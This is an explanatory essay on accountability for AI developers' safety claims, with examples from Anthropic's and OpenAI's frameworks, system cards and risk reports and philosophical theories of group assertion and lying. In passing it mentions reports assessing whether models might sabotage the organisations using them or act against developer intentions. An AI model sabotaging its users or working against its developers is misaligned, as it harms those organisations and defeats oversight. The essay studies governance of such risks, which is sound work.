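# Who answers for an AI developer's published safety claims

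## What developers publish about safety, and in whose name

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, publish documents about the dangers of their models and what they do to limit those dangers. A safety claim is a statement in such a document about how dangerous a model is, what safeguards it has, or whether the developer has kept its commitments. Outside readers have to take most of these claims on trust because the developer runs most of the tests and keeps the records.

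Many people contribute to each document, which the company then issues in its own name. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, co-wrote a report of about 60 pages on whether one of the company's Claude models might sabotage the organisations that use it. Bowman (2025) recounts in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and needed information from hundreds of people. A document like that can be published without any one contributor having checked all of it, and it can contain a sentence that no single person would assert on their own account. If that sentence is false, it is not obvious who has to explain it, correct it or pay for any harm it causes.

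### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Much of a framework consists of thresholds and what the developer must do when a model reaches them. For example, OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore requires safeguards even while only OpenAI's staff use the model.

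A system card, which some developers call a model card, accompanies a particular model and covers its testing, capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It has chapters on weapons risks, hacking, harmful requests, the model's alignment and its possible welfare, as well as ordinary benchmarks.

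A risk report is a periodic account of risk across the whole company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered all the company's models, including those that only staff use, and dealt with security and safeguards as well as what the models can do. Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months. It had tried out the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no comparable document from another leading developer.

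The documents depend on one another, which makes them harder to check. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic calls the catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons low but not negligible, and refers the reader to its August risk report for the reasons. That report covers the company's models and actions up to July 15, and Anthropic published the card on September 1. To test the claim about the new model, a reader therefore has to start from an argument Anthropic made before releasing that model and judge whether the card's additions bring the argument up to date.

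### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic issued its own in September 2023, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). More followed after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with a framework.

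Legislators then built on what the companies had already written. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. A provider can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

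Because the Californian fine depends on what the company itself has written, a developer has some reason to promise little, or to promise it vaguely. Vague wording was common anyway. Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some of these frameworks have changed since, and Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026.

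Anthropic now keeps a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its obligations under the Californian and European rules. Anthropic cautioned in its February risk report that the report might serve some regulatory requirements but was not meant to cover them all. So a company can describe the same safeguard both in a document that a statute requires and in one that it publishes under its own policy, and the legal consequences of an error may differ between the two.

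### Four kinds of claim

The documents mix statements that fail in different ways, and a check that would catch one sort of error can miss another entirely.

Measured results are the easiest to recognise. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring dangerous viruses, where the company regards anything above 0.80 as notable. Such a number can be wrong because someone set up the test badly or miscopied the result. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and 19 days later revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anthropic relabelled several charts in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication because they named the wrong version.

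Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a correctly computed score. Anthropic recently updated a multiple-choice test of virology knowledge. Claude Mythos 5 scores 0.59 on the new version and Claude Opus 5 scores 0.55, but on the old version Opus 5 leads by 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but a reader who saw only one pair of scores could easily conclude that one model knows more. Another test in the same card asks a model to design DNA fragments that slip past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic reports the scores but says it increasingly doubts whether they indicate that the designs would work biologically, so even accurate scores may not be evidence of real danger.

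When a developer describes a safeguard, it makes a factual claim about a system in operation, which repeating a benchmark cannot verify. In the February risk report, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers, programs that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons, "monitor model inputs and outputs in real time". The sentence stated no exceptions, though the report later listed certain customers whom the company had exempted from the filters. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web (2026) drew attention to a disclosure in the company's next risk report, published in August, that the filters had not run on chats by its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The public text of the February passage on exemptions does not mention those chats. However well the classifiers performed in tests, the description would still have been wrong,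 because they were not running on those chats.

Descriptions that were accurate when published can also go out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic stated that it used offline monitoring, a slower check of conversations after they happen, to look for ways around its safeguards. By February 2026 the company had "de-emphasized" this measure because the results gave it too little to act on.

Judgements are harder to test. In February, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". It had used nearly the same words in its pilot sabotage report (Anthropic, 2025), adding that the routes to disaster were not understood well enough for the team to agree on a precise probability. Without a number or a definition of "very low", hardly any event could refute the statement. A year without catastrophe would be likely whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in fifty.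 A critic can still show that the evidence did not support the judgement, or that the company left out contrary evidence.

A company's risk estimate also depends on what the risk is compared with. In the February report, Anthropic distinguished the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk can be low simply because competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic judged the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be very low in both senses, but when another document calls a risk "low", readers need to find out which sense the developer means.

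Between February and September, Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests came to light. Whether the February judgement was reasonable depends on what the company knew, or should have found out, at the time, so the later change does not prove it unreasonable.

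A developer's promise about its future conduct may be insincere when made, but it is not accurate or inaccurate until later, when the developer may break it or describe it differently. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for certain later models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic first described this promise as covering "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". On February 10 it changed "models" to "frontier models" to match the original wording. On its policy page the same day, it described the promise as covering frontier models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. A model only slightly better than Opus 4.5 would fall under the wording in the card but arguably not the wording on the web page. The difference did not affect Opus 4.6, since Anthropic published the report for it that day.

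In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several places where it had breached the letter of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Some statements about the future are too vague to breach. In the Astra card OpenAI says that it plans "to share more information" about its monitoring and deployment practices "in the future", without saying when or how much.

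### Whose names the documents carry

Practice varies, even within one company. The title page of the Fable 5.1 card has only Anthropic's name, and its table of contents lists no contributors or approvers, though it does list Claude's review of the alignment chapter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and the February risk report also have only the company's name at the front.

Some cards identify decision-makers by their post. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic states that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of carrying out its framework, decided which level of protection the model needed. An outsider who knows who held those posts in February 2026 can name the people who decided. But approving a level of protection does not amount to vouching for every statement in the card. OpenAI is less specific in the Astra card. It says that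 for dots, a line of always-on agents that run on the model, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

Other OpenAI cards circulate with long lists of individual names. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a paper on how chatbots refer people to mental health support, credits the 2025 model card for OpenAI's gpt-oss models to the company and then to dozens of people. The names are in alphabetical order by surname, so Sam Altman, the chief executive, comes fourth. The preprint of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card has a similarly long list, alphabetical by first name, to judge by the entry in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026), a paper on image reasoning. These lists show that each person had some part in the work, but an outsider cannot tell from them who wrote the passage on a given safeguard,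 who read the whole card, or whether everyone listed agreed with it.

The pilot sabotage report is the clearest exception to corporate authorship. The web page that released it lists four authors, Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky, and two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote a second review. The authors say they largely agree with both reviews but do not endorse every concern in them, so readers can see who disagreed with whom. The opening pages of Anthropic's report omit the names, which makes them easy to miss.

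Anthropic noted in the pilot that its safety framework did not yet depend on the report. The February 2026 risk report, the first the company published to implement its revised framework, no longer lists names at the front. Two documents are too few to show a policy, and none of the bylines or contributor lists in these cases identify anyone as having approved the whole text. Companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI also publish such papers and may do it differently.

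### Who said it, is it true, and who answers

A reader who doubts a safety claim has to find out who made it, whether it is accurate, and who answers for it if it is not. For example, Anthropic made the February claim about classifiers, at least in the sense that it published the sentence under its name, but there is no public record of which employee drafted it. The claim was inaccurate as a general description of the company's traffic. Asking who answers for that inaccuracy raises at least three questions, which people often treat as one.

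Responsibility means having a duty to get something right, or deserving blame for getting it wrong. It might fall on whoever left the contractors' chats outside the filters, on whoever wrote the sentence without checking what the filters covered, or on a manager who assigned no one to check. It might fall on no one in particular if each of them acted reasonably on what they knew.

Accountability means having to explain what happened and face consequences for it, such as dismissal or a loss of trust. A chief executive can be accountable for other people's errors. A careless drafter whom nobody can identify may deserve blame but never have to explain anything. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report, the company explained itself, but this does not mean that any individual had to. The frameworks often give little help in identifying an accountable person, since Stelling and colleagues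 found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto over major steps.

Liability means owing a legal remedy, such as damages to an injured person or a penalty to the state. It depends on what a particular law prohibits and what someone can prove. A misleading sentence may deserve severe criticism without giving anyone a right to sue. Some laws make a company liable whether or not any of its employees was to blame.

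## Deciding whether the company itself has made the claim

Anthropic published its February sentence about classifiers in its own name. Whether that is enough to make it Anthropic's claim depends on what it takes for an organisation to say something. Philosophers call a statement a group assertion when an organisation makes it as an organisation, whether or not any member would make it personally. They disagree about when a company has made one. They disagree even more about when a company believes what it has published, which one would need to know before calling the statement honest or a lie.

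### Writing together and speaking through someone

*Group Assertion* (Lackey 2017) describes two ways a group can assert something. In one, coordinated assertion, all the members act together to convey one message, as when stranded tourists lay out the words "We Need Help" in the sand. Researchers who compose a sentence together in a shared document do the same. But if each of them writes a different part of the paper, Lackey counts the result as a collection of individual assertions. A system card with separate chapters on weapons, hacking and alignment is probably closer to such a collection.

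Co-authors sometimes state how much of a paper they endorse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential material verify developers' safety claims. According to a note on its first page, each of the 48 authors contributed significant writing, research or review to at least one section, but authorship implies endorsement of every claim only for Miles Brundage, the corresponding author. A reader therefore cannot assume that any of the other 47, or their employers, stand behind a particular sentence. With most system cards, by contrast, only the organisation visibly stands behind the whole text.

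Companies usually speak through people who have the authority to speak for them, which Lackey calls authority-based assertion. A group asserts something in this way when a spokesperson reasonably intends to convey it, has authority to speak for the group on that subject, and is using that authority. The spokesperson can be a team, can communicate in writing, and need not belong to the group. In Lackey's main example, the tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outside spokesperson and explains its official view that smoking is safe, no matter what. At a press conference, someone asks about disease X, which nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson replies that smoking does not cause it. Lackey concludes that Philip Morris has asserted this, although none of its members has.

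A spokesperson still speaks for the company when they are careless. If they miss what the board decided and say the opposite, the company has made the statement and has to retract it. But if they stray outside the agreed subject, or are secretly trying to blow the whistle, the company can disown the statement as theirs alone. By this reasoning, if a developer's authorised drafter negligently misdescribes a safeguard, the developer itself has made a false claim.

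In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig explains the same practice without assuming that a company is an agent. A spokesperson's role, like a judge's or a notary's, works because a community accepts it. Someone who asserts something in person entitles listeners to rely on it. A spokesperson's words similarly commit the group, whose members are supposed to treat the statement as settled when they make plans.

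Lackey objects that authority does not depend on acceptance. If a police chief with sole power over the appointment makes a woman the department's spokesperson, she speaks for the department even if a sexist town and her sexist colleagues refuse to listen. Ludwig answers that the acceptance that matters comes from the wider community, which upholds the legal system under which the chief appointed her. This dispute matters little for AI developers, because hardly anyone would deny that a company makes the claims in a system card on its own website.

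A more important disagreement concerns implied claims. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that Lackey's definition covers whatever a spokesperson means to convey, including what they only hint at. Marsili imagines a company that discovers that its e-cigarettes can explode and then advertises, truthfully, that the smoke is safe. It wants customers to conclude that the product is safe. On Lackey's definition, the company has asserted that the product is safe, but Marsili holds that it has misled people without lying. For Marsili, a company asserts only what its spokesperson explicitly presents as true. It then takes on a duty to give reasons if anyone challenges the statement and is open to criticism if the statement is false.

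Anthropic's sentence about its classifiers does not explicitly rule out exceptions. If the drafters meant readers to understand that the classifiers covered everyone except the customers listed later, the company asserted this under Lackey's definition but at most implied it under Marsili's. That difference may matter little to a reader who relied on the claim. Philosophers also disagree about the basic categories. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the division into coordinated and spokesperson assertion.

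### What a company believes

Hyska (2023) notes in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* that a group can be held responsible for lying only if it is capable of both assertion and belief. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, quotes the definition from a later book by Lackey, which says that a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive about it. Lackey separates this from group bullshit, in which a group says whatever suits its purposes without regard for the facts. In an example that Marsili adapts from Lackey, BP's managers assure the public after an oil spill that the chemicals they are spraying are safe, though they have no idea whether this is true and have never tried to find out.

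The simplest theory of group belief is that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls this the simple summative account. Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, argued that everyday talk about what groups believe better fits joint acceptance, in which the members together accept a view as the group's.

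Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, explains how people commit themselves jointly. Each person openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and all of them know that everyone has done so. After that, no one can normally withdraw alone, and each has the standing to rebuke the others for violating the commitment. To believe something "as a body", they have to talk and act, at least among themselves, as a single believer would. They can also agree to let one person decide for everyone, as when Jane tells Tom to choose where they go and Tom says okay.

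Lackey raises a serious objection to the joint acceptance account in *Group belief*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog. Suppose Philip Morris's directors all believe smoking causes cancer, but for financial reasons they jointly accept the official position that it is harmless. On this account the company believes smoking is harmless, so its advertisements are sincere. Lackey thinks the company is obviously lying. *Group belief reconceived*, a later paper, amends the account to meet the objection. Without the amendment, a developer could make any safety assurance sincere simply by having its leaders resolve to stand by it.

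Lackey ties a group's belief more closely to its members' beliefs. A person can authorise a lawyer to speak for them but cannot authorise anyone to believe for them. So on Lackey's account, as Hormio reports it, a company believes something only if a significant share of the people with authority over the matter believe it for reasons that fit together. Hormio's own account is similar but counts only beliefs that people hold in their roles.

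Hormio also proposes two conditions for an honest group statement. The statement should not conflict with what the group knows, or with what its relevant specialists believe, unless the group gives a coherent reason for the change. The group must also have gathered its evidence and formed its position in good faith. Hormio's example is the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said in 2019 that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had written otherwise for years. Such a spokesperson may be sincere, but the statement can still amount to a lie by the group.

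### Three reviewers with three different objections

Suppose a developer's rule is that a model is safe to release if and only if three claims are true: the tests would have revealed any dangerous ability, the safeguards would stop misuse, and the security would prevent theft of the model. Three reviewers have the final say, and each rejects a different one of these claims.

| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards adequate? | Security adequate? | Safe to release? |
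|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vote | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If the company votes on each premise and draws the conclusion that follows, it concludes that the model is safe, but if it votes directly on the conclusion, it decides unanimously that the model is not safe. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with the same votes, in which three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each worker's views are consistent, but a company that followed the majority on the three premises and the conclusion would accept every premise and reject what follows from them.

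Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of conclusions, including everything that follows from them, if it works for any combination of rational individual views, gives everyone's views equal weight, and treats every proposition alike.

The proof for three people is short. Suppose one person accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so an even-handed rule must accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule accepts none, it must accept "both P and Q", because it has to accept either each statement or its negation. But "both P and Q" implies P, which the rule did not accept.

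In practice, groups therefore relax one of the requirements. They can give the premises priority, let one person decide, discuss the matter until opinions converge, or require a larger majority and leave some questions open. With four propositions, requiring a majority of more than three quarters rules out contradictions. All three reviewers would then have to agree, so the developer would take no position on any premise but would still conclude that the model is unsafe. It would reach the same conclusion if any one reviewer decided alone. Only giving the premises priority produces "safe", and a reader who sees that word in a system card cannot tell which rule the company used.

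Suppose the developer does follow the premises, someone with authority publishes the sentence "The model is safe to release", and the model turns out to be dangerous. Lackey, Ludwig and Marsili would all agree that the company asserted that the model was safe to release.

On Ludwig's account, the sentence is an honest error. He considers a chess club whose members split in the same way over whether to meet in the library, and judges the club's announcement sincere because its members are jointly committed to acting on it. The same conclusion follows from Gilbert's account if the reviewers openly agreed beforehand to be bound by the votes on each premise. List and Pettit offer no theory of lying, but on their analysis "safe" is the company's judgement once it has adopted that rule, and the sentence is a correct report of that judgement.

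The summative account and Lackey's both imply that the company believes the model is unsafe, because all three reviewers believe it and their reasons are compatible. The tests, the safeguards and the security could all be inadequate. The sentence is then a lie if the company intended to be deceptive, which for Lackey includes concealing information. Marsili does not require an intention to deceive, so if the company believes the model is unsafe, publishing the sentence is a lie whatever the motive. But Marsili does not choose between theories of group belief. On Hormio's view, the sentence conflicts with what the relevant specialists believe and is not honest unless the company gives a coherent reason for it.

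Lackey and Hormio seem closer to what readers of a safety document need, because someone who reads that a model is safe will assume that the experts who examined it thought so. The company could avoid the dispute by publishing the votes. If it wrote that most reviewers accepted each condition but none accepted all three, the statement would not count as a lie on any of these accounts.

### A sentence that nobody considered

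Suppose a developer reuses an old system card as a template and accidentally leaves in a claim that its filters cover every user, which is no longer true. The contributors all work on other passages, and the official who approves publication does not notice the claim.

On Lackey's definition, the company has not asserted the claim, because no one intended to convey that information. Lackey reaches the same verdict about a committee whose members each enter information into an automated system, which combines it and publishes a conclusion none of them knows about. Anyone who learns something from the output learns it from the system, not from the committee. The same reasoning would apply to a sentence that a language model drafted and nobody read. If an outside consultant with authority to speak for the company had deliberately written the sentence, the company would have asserted it, as in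 the case of disease X.

Marsili's definition fits the template case more easily. An official with authority to commit the company published explicit words that present something as true, and the definition does not require the official to have thought about each sentence. The company did not lie, since it was no more inclined to believe the sentence false than true. The sentence was an honest but careless error. It would be closer to bullshit if managers knew that the company routinely published old text without checking it and did not care.

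Ludwig's answer depends on what the company meant to convey. A group can assert something that nobody in it has thought about if it follows straightforwardly from the intended message. If managers had approved the message that filters cover every product, a sentence saying that filters cover one of those products would count as the company's claim even if no one had considered it. The company can disown details that go beyond what it intended. Few people, for example, held the Trump administration to its press secretary's remark in 2017 that Hitler had not used chemical weapons. But Ludwig adds that when a group knows what someone has said on its behalf and has had the chance to disavow it, silence may count as endorsement. A reader who suspects that a sentence is a leftover can therefore ask the company about it. If the company then leaves the sentence in place, it will be harder to disown.

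On Gilbert's account, the company has no belief about the sentence unless its staff had agreed to treat whatever the drafters wrote as its position. List and Pettit's analysis covers only questions that a group has taken up, so it attributes no judgement to the company here. If the company has no belief about the sentence, it has not lied. But the engineers who run the filters may know about the gap. If they do, the sentence conflicts with what the company knows and fails Hormio's test of honesty, which makes a lie possible but does not prove one. What a company knows in law is a separate question.

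When a company's safety report contains a false sentence, it is hard to accept that the company did not make the claim, even if nobody there thought about the sentence. Readers cannot tell which sentences someone thought about, and if the others did not count, a developer would have a reason to read its documents less carefully. Lackey criticises a rival theory because a company could use it to deny having made a statement, and comments that groups should not "get off the normative hook so easily". That criticism applies equally to a theory that excuses a company for sentences nobody thought about.

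### Whether "the company claims" is only shorthand

A sceptic will reply that companies have no minds, and that "Anthropic claims" is shorthand for "certain people at Anthropic claim". Lackey calls this the deflationary view, on which a group asserts something if and only if some of its members do. The view usefully directs attention to people who can answer questions.

Lackey's reply starts from the disease X case, where the company made a claim and no member did. The sceptic can answer that the outside spokesperson made it. Lackey responds that spokespeople are not bound by the standards for making a claim. People should assert only what they know, or at least have good reason to believe. A head of department who presents the department's hiring plans to the university, however, should report its view faithfully, even if he or she disagrees with it, and can refer any challenge back to the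 department. Since someone is making a claim that is open to challenge, Lackey concludes that it must be the department.

This argument is convincing for press officers but less so for safety researchers, whom most people would expect to believe the results they write up. The same sentence can be both a person's claim and a company's. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, for example, names its authors and explains how far they agreed with their reviewers, which suggests that they were speaking for themselves as well as for the company.

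Ludwig accepts part of the sceptic's case. He denies that groups are agents and compares group assertion to a legal fiction. Some jurisdictions issue an adopted child with a new birth certificate that names the adoptive parents as the birth parents, so that existing law applies to them without being rewritten. Similarly, saying that a company asserts things lets people hold it to the commitments that an individual speaker would have. The phrase may be shorthand, but it stands for an arrangement among many people that no single employee's statement could replace. A sceptic who accepts this can still hold the company to its system card. According to *Proxy Responsibility* (2026), philosophers have not explored enough how spokespeople and those they represent should share responsibility.

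### A test for readers

To decide whether to treat a statement as the company's own, a reader can first ask whether the person or team that issued it had the authority to speak for the company on that subject. This authority can be informal. Lackey describes a protester who keeps telling reporters what the group thinks and comes to speak for the group because nobody objects. A developer that lets one of its researchers answer safety questions in public for months may give that researcher authority in the same way. Marsili points out that authority can also depend on circumstances. For example, a company's lawyer might be free to speak for the company as long as they don't contradict its earlier statements.

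The channel matters because people authorized to speak for a company are not always speaking for it. If a Philip Morris spokesperson admitted to his wife on holiday that the company ignored evidence, he would be speaking only for himself. A system card on the developer's website is plainly a company statement, while a researcher's post on a personal account usually is not. Interviews are harder to classify because spokespeople switch between speaking for themselves and speaking for their employer, sometimes on purpose. Ludwig cites Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who told a television interviewer that she was "just not buying" a denial from Barack Obama's side, but that she could not speak for President Trump on whether he believed the accusation.

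Finally, the reader should ask whether the statement invites people to rely on it. A flat description of a safeguard does, while a guess or a stated hope does so much less. Readers can learn from a note like the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* whose endorsement they can rely on.

Anthropic's sentence about its classifiers meets all three criteria. The forgotten sentence about filters would too, even though Lackey's definition excludes it, because readers have to judge the sentence without knowing whether anyone at the company thought about the words.

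## Tracing how a claim was drafted, reviewed and approved

How much thought anyone gave to a safety claim depends on how it reached publication. One team runs a test, someone describes the result, colleagues comment on the draft, lawyers and communications staff may edit it, and an executive approves the document or the release it accompanies. Each tends to work from a shorter account of the result than the previous person had. Limits on the result are easily dropped along the way because a sentence often reads better without them.

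### From test result to published sentence

Suppose a developer gives three biologists two days to extract instructions for growing a dangerous virus from a version of its model finished in early May. Their failure to get a complete set is evidence about that version, that virus and two days of effort.

The drafter needs to know which version the biologists tested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available tools. OpenAI may have to make that version specially. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker could get, but the score does not show how the public version responds to an ordinary user. The developer may also keep training the model after the test. If the biologists tested a May version and the developer releases a June version,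 the May result is still relevant, but someone has to argue that the changes since then do not matter.

Rewording can widen a claim too. Changing "the biologists did not get complete instructions in two days" to "the model cannot provide complete instructions" extends the claim to every user and every method. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, so one round cannot support the broader claim. Shortening can also exaggerate a danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If a drafter shortens that to "the model crossed the threshold", readers will assume that a test showed it.

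Internal reviewers can catch such slips only if they see the evidence along with the draft. Anthropic noted in its October 2024 review that an internal Capability Report disclosed which techniques were missing from some of its tests. A reviewer who had that report could have asked for a caveat in anything based on it, without relying on the writer of a summary to mention the gap.

Legal and communications staff may have good reasons to cut material, such as protecting privacy or not helping an attacker, but a cut can make an accurate passage false. If the draft says that filters cover everyone except two named customers, an editor who removes the names for confidentiality has to keep the words "except two customers". Readers can tell that something was removed if a line is blacked out, but not if the sentence is rewritten to hide the gap. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness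 Framework specifies what these staff may change, or whether the people who ran a test see the edited sentence.

The approver may then read only a conclusion, such as "the model gives little help with biological weapons". That could be a fair judgement from twenty tests, but the approver can't tell from the wording that one of them used the May version. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, describes a system card as a compressed version of the developer's internal file, in which readers may see the outcome without the evidence behind it. The frameworks do at least name the internal documents, so an outsider who doubts a sentence in an OpenAI card can ask which Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report it came from.

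### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company's subject experts assess the risks and write the risk report. Colleagues then comment on it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and points that need more evidence. Anthropic says it "may" use their comments to improve the text, and it usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.

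The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the internal feedback and any outside comments available by then, so both can see objections that the drafters did not accept. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any model development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead.

Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that chooses some of the company's directors. Normally the board and the trust only have to be informed, but both must approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

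The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it, approves decisions about models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for documenting such a post, against a median of 0% for the twelve companies they scored. Having a single official gives readers someone to ask about, but the same person can end up approving a report, interpreting the rules it has to satisfy, and hearing complaints about it.

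Anthropic's noncompliance procedure partly deals with this conflict. Employees can report a possible breach anonymously, and can send the report to an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, record what it finds, correct confirmed breaches and protect whoever reported them from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. The company tells the board promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but decides for itself whether to tell the public.

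In February 2026, Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might violate the policy. This could suit an engineer who suspects a sentence is wrong but does not want to accuse anyone.

At least 200 employees receive the full, unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July, the policy entitled everyone with regular clearance to the unredacted report. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. A wide readership helps because an engineer may notice a mistake in the description of a system they run. But the policy does not require any of these readers to check a particular passage, and each can easily assume someone else has.

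About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside organisation to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The assessment does not cover the substance of the decisions. The reviewer could correctly confirm that the chief executive received the report and the feedback, even if a sentence in the report about filters was false. Outside review of a report's contents is separate and required only in limited circumstances.

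Williams and Freund assessed the February version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and concluded that its transparency measures still relied largely on self-reporting. They thought Anthropic could also have required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Version 3.4 has no such requirement.

The approval also applies to a particular date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A risk report describes Anthropic's models and practices as of that date, and the company does not guarantee that any later information in it is complete. After that, the company promises either to keep its safeguards as described or to report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. Since the reports are three to six months apart, a description can be wrong for months without the company breaching its policy.

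### What governs system cards

These steps apply only to risk reports. The policy does not specify who drafts system cards. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to release models. Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, which it can do in a system card. But the policy does not require the officer or anyone else to approve the card itself. Anthropic says it aims to hold risk reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards. A lower standard may be reasonable for documents it produces with every new model, but readers who know only the procedure for risk reports could easily overestimate how much checking a card has had.

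When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, it noted that California's SB 53 would make practices such as publishing system cards, until then voluntary, mandatory for developers of the most powerful models in January 2026. The announcement describes how the company assesses risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents, but not who approves a card's wording. A company can meet a duty to publish without making any one person responsible for checking the whole text.

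Employees may also find it harder to challenge a card than a risk report. Anthropic's reporting channel covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A false statement in a risk report could count as a breach, since the policy says these reports should be candid and informative. It is much less clear that a mistake in a card's benchmark table would.

### Who decides at other developers

At OpenAI, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough to need one, a Safeguards Report on the protections and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger protections. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms.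 The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information.

These steps lead to a decision about a model. OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each category of danger it tracks and its reasons for release, but it does not say who approves what it publishes. So the leaders who judged the safeguards for dots sufficient may not have approved the wording of the GPT-6 Astra card.

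These rules come from the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI expected to revise it before any model reached the "Critical" level. GPT-6 Astra has since reached that level, so a later version may exist. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. From this, a regulator can tell which company to write to, but not which person checked a claim. OpenAI also reports its risk assessments in a model report, separate from the system card, and a regulator who can see both can compare them. OpenAI has a procedure for changing the framework itself, which the legal department oversees, and major revisions go to a board committee and the Irish company's directors. It has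 not set out a similar procedure for system cards.

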